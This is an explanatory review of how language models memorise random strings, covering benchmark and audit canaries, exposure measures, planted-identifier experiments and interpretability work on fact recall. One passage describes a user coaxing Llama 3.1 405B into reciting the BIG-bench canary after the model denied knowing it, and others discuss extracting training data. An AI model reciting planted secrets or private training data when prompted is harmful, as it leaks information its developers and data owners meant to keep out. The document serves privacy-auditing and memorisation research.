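# Verbatim memorisation in language models: canary strings and the search for interpretable structure

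## What memorisation, canary strings and features are

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection, and it can reproduce parts of that collection word for word. Most of what it reproduces is ordinary text, such as software licences or Bible verses, but some is random. Given the first characters of a long, randomly generated identifier, a model will sometimes produce the rest correctly. A random string of 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) has 16³² possible values, roughly 3 × 10³⁸, and its first half carries no information about its second. So a string that the model completes correctly must have been in the training data, and the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, must contain whatever is needed to reproduce it.

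Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its explanations usually rely on properties that many inputs share, such as a word being plural or a name belonging to an athlete. A random string shares almost nothing with other text, so it is not obvious what an explanation of its recall would consist of.

### Verbatim recall and how researchers measure it

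A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of characters. Given some tokens as a prompt, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again, and text comes out. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore a product of single steps, which Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write for a prompt $p$ and a continuation $y$ of $\ell$ tokens as

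$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose each hexadecimal digit is one token. A model that never trained on the string can give the correct digit a probability of only about 1/16 at each step, so the product of these probabilities shrinks to almost nothing within a few digits. A model that recites the string gives each correct digit a probability close to 1. Training on the string makes the model more likely to recite it, because training raises the probability of the actual next token, whether that token follows from a rule of grammar or is there by chance.

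Verbatim recall, or regurgitation, is a model's word-for-word reproduction of a training sequence. The usual test for it relies on greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt has only one possible continuation. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopted a definition under which a string is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model produces it under greedy decoding when prompted with some *k* tokens that come directly before it in the training data. For example, the training data might include the sentence "The boathouse inventory lists nine paddles, a trumpet and one left boot." If each word counts as one token and the first six words make the model produce the rest, the rest is extractable with six tokens of context. If the model instead continues with more likely items,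 such as a tent and two life jackets, the rest is not extractable with those six tokens, though a longer prompt might still make the model produce it.

Prompt length makes a large difference in practice. On a sample weighted towards repeated text, Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of sequences from a model of 6 billion parameters with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. A failed extraction is thus weak evidence that a model has not stored something. (The *k* here has nothing to do with "k-eidetic" memorisation, a term that *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) also covers, where *k* limits the number of training examples that contain the string.)

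Many studies fix *k* at 32. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) prompts with 32 tokens, compares the next 32 with the original, and counts the sequence as memorised only if all of them match. This criterion is brittle. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) rechecked sequences that the 2023 paper had listed as 32-extractable, and 10 to 20% failed. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, and the researchers suspect the cause was small numerical differences between hardware and implementations. A softer criterion appears in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), where a continuation counts as probabilistically extractable if the model gives it high probability, whether or not greedy decoding would produce it.

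Matching text does not prove memorisation either. A model can repeat a passage because the prompt contains it and asks for it to be repeated, and Cooper and colleagues found that this works equally well on text the model never trained on. A model can also predict some continuations without having memorised them. On Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token endings from outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from inside it. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare each candidate with similar text that the model cannot have memorised, and claim memorisation only above that baseline. For a long random string, the baseline is practically zero. If a model produces such a string when it was not in the prompt and the model had no search tool to find it, predictability is not a serious alternative explanation. This is a large part of why such strings are useful in arguments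 about memorisation.

### Recall, knowledge and overfitting

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) uses documents about invented events to distinguish two kinds of memorisation. Verbatim memorisation occurs when a model reproduces exact tokens, and factual memorisation occurs when it can answer questions about a fact it 	saw only in documents. Different training conditions favoured each kind. When invented documents made up half or all of the training batches, the models appeared to memorise them verbatim with no visible period of generalisation, so the researchers cut the share to 5%. Question answering improved least when the models trained on bare structured lists of the facts, and more when they trained on varied documents.

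A random identifier is an odd case under this division. A model can encounter the same fact in many wordings, but the identifier has only one, so knowing it means being able to recite it.

Memorisation also differs from overfitting, in which further training improves a model's predictions on the training data but worsens them on new text. A model can memorise text while it generalises well and is still improving. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) found that recall of random strings began early in training, long before their models reached their best performance on new text. Eichin and colleagues report something similar for natural-language sequences in Pythia, a family of openly released models. In the one-billion-parameter version, the error on sequences that the model would end up memorising diverged from the error on comparison sequences within the first 1% of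 training.

### Audit canaries and benchmark canaries

Researchers use the word "canary", after the bird in the coal mine, for two kinds of planted string.

An audit canary is a made-up secret that researchers insert into training data to measure memorisation. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues inserted random sequences a varying number of times, then compared the probabilities the trained model assigned to them with those it assigned to equivalent sequences left out of training. The method is still in use. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) assigns random reference codes to a fixed pool of 95 Windows screenshots during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. At test time, the experimenters mask the part of the screenshot that contained the code, so the model has to recall the code rather than copy it.

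A benchmark canary is meant to keep text out of training. Benchmarks are standard test sets, and a model's score means little if it has trained on the questions. Benchmark developers therefore put a unique random identifier into their files. *BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of how well developers build such tests, asks for one in the main public evaluation code and in every public prompt or data file. Companies that scrape the web can then drop any document containing the identifier. If a finished model reproduces it anyway, that is a sign that test material got into its training data. This all depends on goodwill, and as *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out, the identifier does nothing to stop a developer who wants to train on the test data.

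Audit canaries and benchmark canaries also differ sharply in how many copies appear in the training data. Whoever plants an audit canary chooses how often it occurs, which can be just once. A benchmark canary is meant not to occur at all, but if nobody filters on it, there may be many copies, because the identifier appears in many files. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later benchmarks included the canary of BIG-bench, a large 2022 benchmark, in their own canaries, and writers of posts about AI evaluation pasted it in as well. The post names several leading models that have reproduced it. Outsiders cannot count the copies in a company's private training data, yet repetition strongly affects recall. Carlini and colleagues found that the share of extractable sequences grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. Reciting a benchmark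 canary that was copied many times therefore shows less about a model's ability to memorise than reciting a secret that appeared once in its training data.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. A layer does not replace it. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, in two steps:

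$$x' = x + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x').$$

The attention heads in the first step move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens and brings a weighted mixture of information from them into the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) in the second step works on one position at a time. It maps the vector to a larger set of units, called neurons, passes each through a simple non-linear function, and projects the result back to the original size. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities for the next token. The vectors computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the input while the network's learned weights stay the same.

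At the comma in the boathouse sentence, the attention heads have to gather enough of the preceding words to tell this inventory from others, and some component has to add a vector that raises the score of the correct next word. English grammar helps a little here because "a" is a likely word after that comma, but it doesn't help in the middle of a random identifier.

### Features, superposition and the tools for finding them

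A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if the activation vector is a sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where each $W_i$ is a feature's direction and $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. In the standard illustration, which uses vectors for single words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. Elhage and colleagues discuss three working definitions of a feature but do not commit firmly to any. This matters for random strings, because "this is the identifier from that file" is also a property of the input, and whether it counts as a feature depends on how broad the definition is.

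A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are *nearly* at right angles. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. To show that this can happen, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them, with a function at the end that sets negative numbers to zero. The network represented only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but more than two when each was usually absent. Overlap causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like a faint presence of others, but features that are rarely present rarely interfere. Few properties of text are rarer than the presence of one particular identifier, so on this picture a network could have a direction for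 it with little interference. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy models to real networks.

A circuit is a subgraph of a network's components that carries out an identifiable computation. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge XAI MPhil L193 2025 Lecture5* (2025) describes how to search for circuits, whose components may be whole heads and MLPs or single neurons. The researcher first picks a behaviour and collects prompts that elicit it. In one of the lecture's examples, the prompt says that a war began in 1732 and breaks off after the "17" of the year it ended, which a good model completes with a number above 32. It is easy to write thousands of variations on such a prompt, whereas a single random string provides essentially one prompt, plus longer and shorter versions of it.

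Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a way of looking for features without deciding beforehand what they are. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are the directions in the dictionary and almost all of the strengths $f_i$ are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. Researchers then inspect the passages that activate a given direction and try to say what they have in common. This works best for properties that recur. A direction that only one string in the whole corpus would ever use does very little to improve the reconstruction.

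### Double descent

Double descent is a pattern in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. Textbooks long taught only the first fall and the rise, which begins once the model is large enough to fit accidents of its training set. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that the error can fall a second time if the model keeps growing past the point of interpolation, where it fits the training data exactly. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in modern networks in *Deep Double Descent*, both as the model grows and as training continues. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* places the peak in error where a model is only just able to fit its training set. This bears on memorisation because a model at that peak has barely enough room to store its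 examples one by one. The pattern's reach is limited, since *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it is no longer expected when developers stop training early. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also shows it in a plain linear model.

### What might lie behind a recalled string

The dispute about canary strings goes back to a comment by LawrenceC on the first post of *Fact Finding*, a series about Google DeepMind researchers' largely unsuccessful attempt to reverse-engineer how a language model recalls facts. LawrenceC argued that recalling canary strings is pure memorisation, a task in which the examples a model has seen give no information about those it hasn't, so there may be no general features behind it for interpretability to find. On a rival account, each memorised item has its own direction in the network,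 called a data-point feature, which researchers could at least look for. Others hold that recall reuses the mechanisms of ordinary language modelling, so its parts would be familiar even though its output is strange.

These accounts can overlap, since ordinary attention heads might well feed a direction that represents a single string, but they lead to different expectations. The evidence for a direction per item comes from very small networks and may not carry over to language models with billions of weights. It also matters whether anyone can locate recall. If a string depends on a few components of its own, disabling them should remove that string and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, which should be much harder if the string shares its components with everything else. A failed search would not settle the question, because a direction for one string might exist but escape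 current tools such as SAEs. The answer may also matter little, since a model could store any number of random identifiers that play no part in anything people want to understand about it.

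## Evidence that language models reproduce rare random strings

Experiments with audit canaries can measure how much of each secret a model has retained. Reports that commercial models reproduce benchmark canaries are less controlled, but they matter because these models are very large and nobody was trying to make them memorise a random string.

### Exposure, a measure of partial recall

A model can retain something about a secret without being able to recite it. It might give the right code a slightly higher probability than other codes, though not enough for the code to come out when someone prompts for it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues introduced a measure called exposure that picks up such traces. The experimenter lists every value the secret could have had, computes the probability that the model gives to each, and sorts the list. If the true secret has rank $r$ among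 the candidates in a set $\mathcal{Y}$, then, in the notation of *Unmasking the Secret Code*,

$$\mathrm{exposure}(r) = \log_2 |\mathcal{Y}| - \log_2 r.$$

A nine-digit secret has a billion candidates, and $\log_2 10^9$ is about 29.9, so a secret ranked first has an exposure of 29.9 bits. A secret ranked 1,000th has 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits. Someone working down the sorted list would need 1,000 guesses to find it, while a blind search might need a billion. Each further bit of exposure halves the number of guesses.

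If the model never trained on the secret, the true value is equally likely to land anywhere on the list, so the chance of an exposure of at least $e$ bits is about $2^{-e}$. One canary in eight will reach 3 bits by chance, but only one in a million will reach 19.9. A small rise in exposure is therefore weak evidence of memorisation for a single canary, but it can be clear evidence when it appears across hundreds.

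Greedy decoding may not produce a secret even when the model ranks it as the most likely candidate. Suppose the secret is 74, and the model gives the first digit 3 a probability of 0.4 and the first digit 7 a probability of 0.3. After a 3, all ten digits are equally likely, and after a 7, the digit 4 has a probability of 1. The code 74 then has a probability of 0.3, far more than any other code, but greedy decoding picks 3 as the first digit and so cannot produce it. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* measures exposure and exact recovery separately.

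A long identifier has too many possible values for anyone to score them all. But if a model gives one continuation more than half of the total probability, no other continuation can outrank it, so its exposure must be at the maximum, and there is no need to score the others.

### The BIG-bench canary in commercial models

In October 2024 the link-blog post *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* passed on a report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base reproduce the BIG-bench canary. GPT-4-base is the version of GPT-4 before the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Claude 3 Opus and two models that were at the frontier when the post appeared, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

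A user of the forum LessWrong also got the BIG-bench canary string from Llama 3.1 405B. The user first tried Meta's own chat site, but after the second question the system ran a web search and took its answer from the results, so the test gave no evidence of memorisation. The user then moved to a site for comparing models, hoping that the model there had no search tool, and asked three questions, one more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had needed: what a canary string is, whether the model knew about the BIG-bench one, and whether it could try to provide it. The model's second reply denied specific knowledge of the string, but its third gave the correct value.

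So a model's denial that it can recall something is poor evidence that it hasn't memorised it, and so is a single failed attempt. The same user tried GPT-4o mini, which responded with a short hexadecimal string that matches nothing on the web. When the user wrote the benchmark's name in all capitals, the model described a test suite that doesn't exist. With the usual spelling, "BIG-bench", it mostly described the right one. If capitalisation can determine whether the model identifies the benchmark, a handful of failed attempts to produce the canary doesn't show that the string is absent from its weights.

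The three questions to Llama contained no part of the string, so the model cannot have copied it from the prompt, and the string is too long to guess by luck. A random identifier in the common "version 4" format has 32 hexadecimal digits, or 128 bits. The format fixes 6 of those bits and the other 122 are random, so there are 2¹²², or about 5.3 × 10³⁶, possible identifiers. A program making a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in twelve billion of guessing a particular identifier. Even a partial match would be strong evidence of memorisation, because the chance of guessing just the first eight digits is about one in 4.3 billion.

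The remaining weakness of such tests is that the model might have used a search tool. The Llama user could only hope that the second site had none. Anyone can rule out a search with an open-weight model by running it on a machine without an internet connection. If a model is available only through a company's servers, the tester has to trust the company's description of the set-up.

### What a correct answer proves

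A correct answer shows that the canary was in the training data, but the model could have learned it from a blog post rather than the benchmark.

Separate evidence suggests that GPT-4 was trained on the benchmark itself, not only on its canary string. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) lists BIG-bench among the test sets that leaked into GPT-4's training data, citing OpenAI. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* quotes tests on 19 BIG-bench tasks, in which GPT-4-base perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four. The post also suggests that language models do so well on benchmarks because they are trained on test data, but four tasks and one model are weak evidence for such a general claim. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the post reports only that the model reproduced the canary string.

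Gemini 3 Pro may have been trained on documents that contain the canary string but not the benchmark questions. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company chooses not to filter on canary strings. Instead, it searches for the text of benchmark questions and removes documents that contain it. The post argues that this is weaker than filtering on canaries, because Google can only search for benchmarks it has thought to include. Orr replied in the comments that it is stronger, although he would use both methods if it were up to him.

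They worry about different leaks. A canary filter catches an obscure benchmark that nobody at Google has heard of, if its developers included the canary, while a search for question text catches a well-known question copied without it. One of the author's own examples favours Orr. Ornithologists arguing online about a benchmark question on hummingbirds would be unlikely to include a canary string, so a canary filter would let the discussion through. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, says that Google is not filtering out the string aggressively enough, but points out that the string can appear in other posts. According to Orr, Google was not trying to remove it.

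Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that Anthropic's public statements strongly imply that the company filters on canaries, but does not guess how this one got through. One possibility is that the filter looks for an exact match and missed a copy with a line break in the middle.

The model has stored a random string whether or not the benchmark itself leaked, so the distinction matters little for the study of memorisation. However, the commercial cases cannot show how many copies of the string it took for the model to memorise it.

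### Random identifiers planted during pretraining

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to control that number. Their main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of English web text. Each combination has a standard model and a "perturbed" one, whose training data also contained planted texts such as book passages, test questions and biographies. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller datasets. They first removed web documents that matched the planted texts, so that the counts would be right. The planted copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

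Only the biographies are relevant to random strings. Each describes an invented person in a fixed series of sentences covering nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address and occupation, and ends with a random identifier. A model could predict some of these details from others, since someone born in Phoenix is probably American, but it could not predict the identifier.

When the prompt contained the whole biography up to the identifier, the models could generate the identifier, with a high success rate for heavily repeated biographies. When the prompt contained only the person's name, they could not, and continued with a generic statement instead. They could still pick the right identifier from a short list of candidates, but this test is much easier, because choosing correctly among ten candidates demonstrates at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, of exposure, compared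 with the 122 bits of a full random identifier.

Across the various personal details, the 8-billion-parameter model that trained on 100 billion tokens reached nearly 100% accuracy with just 16 copies, provided that the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Fewer copies left weaker traces. Wei and colleagues also tested whether someone could tell planted biographies from similar ones that the model had never seen, using only the model's average error on the text. They scored this by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted biography has a lower error than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is chance. For the 8-billion-parameter model with 500 billion training tokens, the results were:

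| Copies in training | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A single copy among 500 billion tokens left almost nothing that this test could detect. At 64 copies the separation was perfect.

Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion, even though both corpora contained the same copies, so memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the corpus, not only on the number of copies. Larger models memorised texts after fewer copies than smaller ones. Timing also had a strong effect. In a set of 1-billion-parameter models, texts planted only in the first quarter of training were no longer memorised by the end, whereas texts planted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than if the same copies had been spread over the whole run.

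These results appear to conflict with the BIG-bench reports, in which chat models produced the canary when people asked for it by name. The Hubble models could not do this for a person's identifier. Differences in size and later training probably explain some of the gap, because a chat assistant has learned to answer questions and the Hubble models only continue text. The variety of contexts in the training data may explain more. Wei and colleagues also trained models on differently worded versions of each biography. At high numbers of copies, the 8-billion-parameter version was better at producing personal details from a name alone than the model trained on exact duplicates. The BIG-bench canary appears in many different contexts, some of which discuss it by name. If an identifier always follows the same seven sentences, nothing in the training text teaches a model to connect it with anything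 else.

### When the context gives the secret away

Repetition does surprisingly little if the model can find the secret somewhere else. *Unmasking the Secret Code* demonstrates this with fine-tuning experiments, many of them on a toy task in which a model learns to rewrite rough emails in a formal style. Each canary is an email whose rewritten version ends with a four-digit code. In some runs the original email also contains the code, and in others the experimenters have masked it. Training rewards the model only for predicting the rewritten version:

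$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the original email and $y$ is the rewritten one.

Models trained with the code visible in $x$ learned to reproduce it but failed to recall it once the experimenters removed it from the input, even after extensive repetition. When the code was masked during training, a few repetitions could be enough for reliable recall. The formula suggests that this is because a model that copies a visible code already gives each digit a probability near 1, the logarithm of which is near 0, so these tokens contribute almost no error for training to reduce. If the code is masked, the model can reduce the error only by storing the code.

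A benchmark file might print its canary at the top and again beside every question. These experiments did not test whether pretraining works in the same way. If it does, only the first appearance in a stretch of text trains the model to store the string, because the model can copy the later ones. The model would then be much more likely to memorise a string that appears once in each of a thousand documents than one that appears a thousand times in a single document.

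How well a model memorises a canary can also depend on the other canaries in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on a mixture of canaries that appeared 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 times. Canaries that appeared only twice had an exposure well above the baseline, and greedy decoding reproduced many of those that appeared four times. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same amount of training but included every canary just twice, exposure fell to the baseline. Two appearances therefore left a detectable trace in this model only when other canaries appeared more often.

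Wei and colleagues found much less interference. They trained separate models with only the book passages and paraphrases, only the private data or only the test questions, and each behaved like the model trained on everything. But they compared quite different kinds of text, so their result doesn't show whether many strings of the same kind make each other easier to memorise. The email codes may have done so, since they all had the same format and appeared in the same place.

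### The two phases of learning a random string

The process of memorisation is easiest to observe when a model trains repeatedly on one random string. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained models from the Pythia, Phi and Llama 2 families this way, mostly on strings of 1,024 letters. They drew the letters independently from alphabets of 2, 4, 7, 13 or 26, with one token per letter, and measured the share of positions where the model's most probable next token was correct.

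In most models, accuracy rose quickly at first and then levelled off. During this guessing phase, the model learned which letters occur in the string and stopped giving probability to the rest of its vocabulary, but it did not learn their order. Accuracy therefore plateaued at the level of random guessing among those letters, which is 50% for two letters and about 4% for 26. In Pythia-1B, the plateau came after about eight passes over the string. In the memorisation phase that followed, the model's predictions became increasingly definite and accuracy climbed towards 100%. A letter's position in the string generally had no relation to when the model learned it.

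Llama 2 13B skipped the guessing phase when the strings used ordinary letters. It could infer the alphabet from about 100 tokens of context, without any training on the string, so its accuracy started at the guessing level. When the alphabet consisted of unusual tokens, it went through both phases like the other models.

The unexpected result concerns entropy, the average unpredictability of a letter, which for letter probabilities $P(a)$ is

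$$H = -\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a).$$

An even choice between two letters has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even choice among 26 has 4.7 bits. Low-entropy strings were easier to guess, but in the memorisation phase the models learned high-entropy strings faster. They reached full accuracy first on strings drawn from 13 or 26 letters and last on those drawn from two or four, which Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B had not fully memorised after 100 passes. To check that entropy was responsible rather than the number of letters, Speicher and colleagues made strings from all 26 letters but used "a" so often that the entropy matched that of the smaller alphabets. These strings showed the same pattern.

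A random string of 1,024 letters contains about 4,800 bits of information if the alphabet has 26 letters, and 1,024 bits if it has two. The models memorised the strings from the larger alphabet in fewer passes, even though those strings contain nearly five times as much information.

One explanation is that a model recalls each letter from the few letters before it. With two letters there are only 32 different runs of five, so each occurs about 32 times in the string, followed sometimes by one letter and sometimes by the other. With 26 letters there are almost 12 million possible runs of five, and nearly every run in the string occurs just once. Consistent with this explanation, when Speicher and colleagues replaced everything except a short stretch before the target with random letters from the same alphabet late in training, Pythia-1B still predicted nearly all targets correctly for the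 larger alphabets. When they deleted the earlier text instead, accuracy dropped sharply, so accuracy also depended on context that showed what kind of string it was. The explanation can't be complete, though, because when they built strings with more predictive short prefixes but the same overall letter frequencies, the models did not memorise them any faster.

Speicher and colleagues also conclude that models do not store such strings in compressed form, because the more compressible strings took longer to learn. This conclusion seems premature, because their experiment measured how many passes a model needs to learn a string, not how much storage the string takes up once learned.

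Models also got better at memorising with practice. Pythia-1B needed 29 passes to reach 99% accuracy on its first 26-letter string, but only eight after it had memorised 15 others, although it gradually forgot the old strings as it learned new ones. This may partly explain the email code results, since training on the heavily repeated canaries could have helped the model memorise the rarer ones. Ordinary training data contains many serial numbers, hashes and keys, so a large language model has presumably had plenty of this practice before it is trained on any particular canary.

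### Which canaries leave the strongest trace

If some random strings are easier to memorise than others, the choice of canary affects how much memorisation an audit finds. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, think this explains why companies that plant canaries tend to report very little memorisation, while outside researchers keep extracting training data from similar models. The companies typically plant sequences of random tokens, which are not necessarily the easiest thing to memorise, and the outside researchers report whatever they managed to extract.

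Panda and colleagues attached a one-token secret to a piece of ordinary text, using a token that was rare in the training data or to which the model gave a low probability at that point. They planted 1,000 of these canaries in a fine-tuning set of 36 million tokens, then tested whether a simple threshold on the model's error could distinguish them from similar canaries left out of training. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold detected 49.6% of the new canaries in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, compared with 4.2% for the earlier method. These rates measure detection, so they don't show that the model could reproduce half of the secrets.

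Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, tested whether a model could recite canaries. They fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on emails from the energy company Enron, with canaries mixed in. They then prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of a canary and compared its next ten tokens with the original, allowing up to five errors. Because a model can get some endings right from its general knowledge of language, they subtracted its successes on an equal number of unseen canaries.

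Mitchell and colleagues' best canaries were emails that a language model wrote at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. The emails were odd but still recognisable as text, whereas at an extremely high temperature the output becomes a sequence of uniformly random tokens. The researchers trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Canaries closer to ordinary text left the strongest trace when there were few additional weights, and the best level of randomness rose as the number of weights grew. That level was also lower for getting the model to recite a canary than for only detecting its trace.

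This does not necessarily contradict the finding that models memorise high-entropy strings faster, because the two studies cover different ranges of entropy. A uniformly random token from Gemma's vocabulary of about 260,000 has 18 bits of entropy, while the most random strings that Speicher and colleagues used in their main experiments had 4.7 bits per token. Their models could also adjust all their weights over dozens of passes. Memorability may well rise with entropy up to a point and then fall, with that point depending on how much training can change the model. A hexadecimal identifier probably lies between the extremes, since each digit has 4 bits and a token that covers two or three digits has 8 or 12.

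### How rare the strings are

A benchmark canary can be random in content and still appear many times in the training data. As a rough guide, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens were enough for the Hubble models to recall planted details almost perfectly when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Wei and colleagues put the training data of Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as much, so the same relative frequency would take 2,400 copies. A large model would probably need fewer, because bigger models memorise after fewer repetitions, and fewer still if many of the copies came late in training. Slightly altered copies of the surrounding text might also count.

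There could plausibly be a few hundred or a few thousand copies of the BIG-bench canary. A password that appears in one email on one web page is more like the Hubble biographies that appeared only once, which left almost no detectable trace.

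## The case that a random string leaves no structure to interpret

The argument that there is nothing to interpret in a recalled canary string grew out of a failed attempt to explain an easier kind of recall, that of which sport an athlete plays. In December 2023, Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah published *Fact Finding*, five posts on how a language model recalls this fact. They found which part of the model looks up the sport, but not how that part does it, and they came to suspect that there may be no better explanation.

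### Where Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

The researchers gave the language model Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. A name gives little clue to the sport, so the model must have memorised most of the answers.

Recall happens in three stages. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 bring the first name to the position of the surname, where the residual stream contains roughly the sum of a vector for "Michael" and a vector for "Jordan". The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Attention heads in later layers then move the sport to the end of the prompt, where it raises the score of the right word.

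The researchers removed everything they could while keeping the middle stage. This left a chain of five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that mapped the summed names to one of three sports. All its weights came from Pythia, and it gave the right sport for 86% of the names in a filtered set, compared with 33% for random guessing. The researchers still had to explain what those neurons compute.

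### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The sum of two name vectors is an awkward starting point. Suppose a neuron scores each full name by adding a contribution from the first name to one from the surname. Then

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan}),$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Jordan and Duncan both played basketball, but a neuron with a high score for both of them must also have a high score for at least one of the swapped names. The model therefore needs a non-linear step that responds to the combination, as a logical AND does.

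The simpler hypothesis, single-step detokenisation, was that individual neurons compute this AND directly. Such a neuron could add up the matching names, subtract 1 and set negative results to zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{is\_Michael} + \text{is\_Jordan} - 1).$$

The neuron outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for every other Michael or Jordan. To save space, each neuron would do this for several athletes at once, which would cause some false alarms, and each athlete would activate several neurons. Those neurons' contributions to the right sport would add up, while the false alarms would mostly cancel out.

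In the third post, the Google DeepMind researchers reported evidence against this. If every neuron works directly from the names, the five layers shouldn't need each other's output. But performance dropped significantly when the researchers cut the connections between pairs of layers, especially those from layer 2. A neuron that detects Michael Jordan should also matter for every fact the model knows about him. The researchers disabled neurons one at a time and compared the effects on nine facts about Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, apart from a moderate correlation between his draft year and an Olympic year.

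They also measured how strongly a neuron responds to a full name beyond its responses to the two parts:

$$\text{excess} = E(A, B) - E(\text{not } A, B) - E(A, \text{not } B) + E(\text{not } A, \text{not } B).$$

Here $A$ means that the first name matches, $B$ means that the surname matches, and each $E$ is an average activation. The excess is 1 for an AND and 0 for a plain sum. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the excess that reached the output came from neurons that computed the AND themselves and passed it on directly. The other neurons mostly used ANDs from earlier layers. The researchers were wary of such a complicated measure, but it agrees with the two simpler tests.

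Their other hypothesis was hash and lookup. A hash function turns its input into something that looks random, so even similar inputs get unrelated outputs. The early layers would turn "Michael Jordan" into a vector nearly at right angles to the vector for any other name, even a similar one like Michael Duncan, and later layers would map these scrambled vectors to sports. The lookup would contain all the stored knowledge, and the hashing would work the same way for famous and unknown names.

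The hypothesis also failed in this strict form. A linear classifier should do no better than chance on scrambled vectors, but it was right about half the time on the summed names before the first of the five layers. Its accuracy then improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a marked jump between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones.

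The weaker claim that hashing is part of the mechanism survived. The researchers measured how thoroughly each layer destroys the additive relation between real and swapped names, on a scale from 0 (the relation is intact) to 1 (swapped names are no closer to the real ones than arbitrary names are). Most of the MLPs scored 0.6 to 0.7, but only 0.2 to 0.4 when their weights were randomly shuffled, so training seems to have made them better at scrambling. However, the weaker claim turned out to be extremely hard to falsify.

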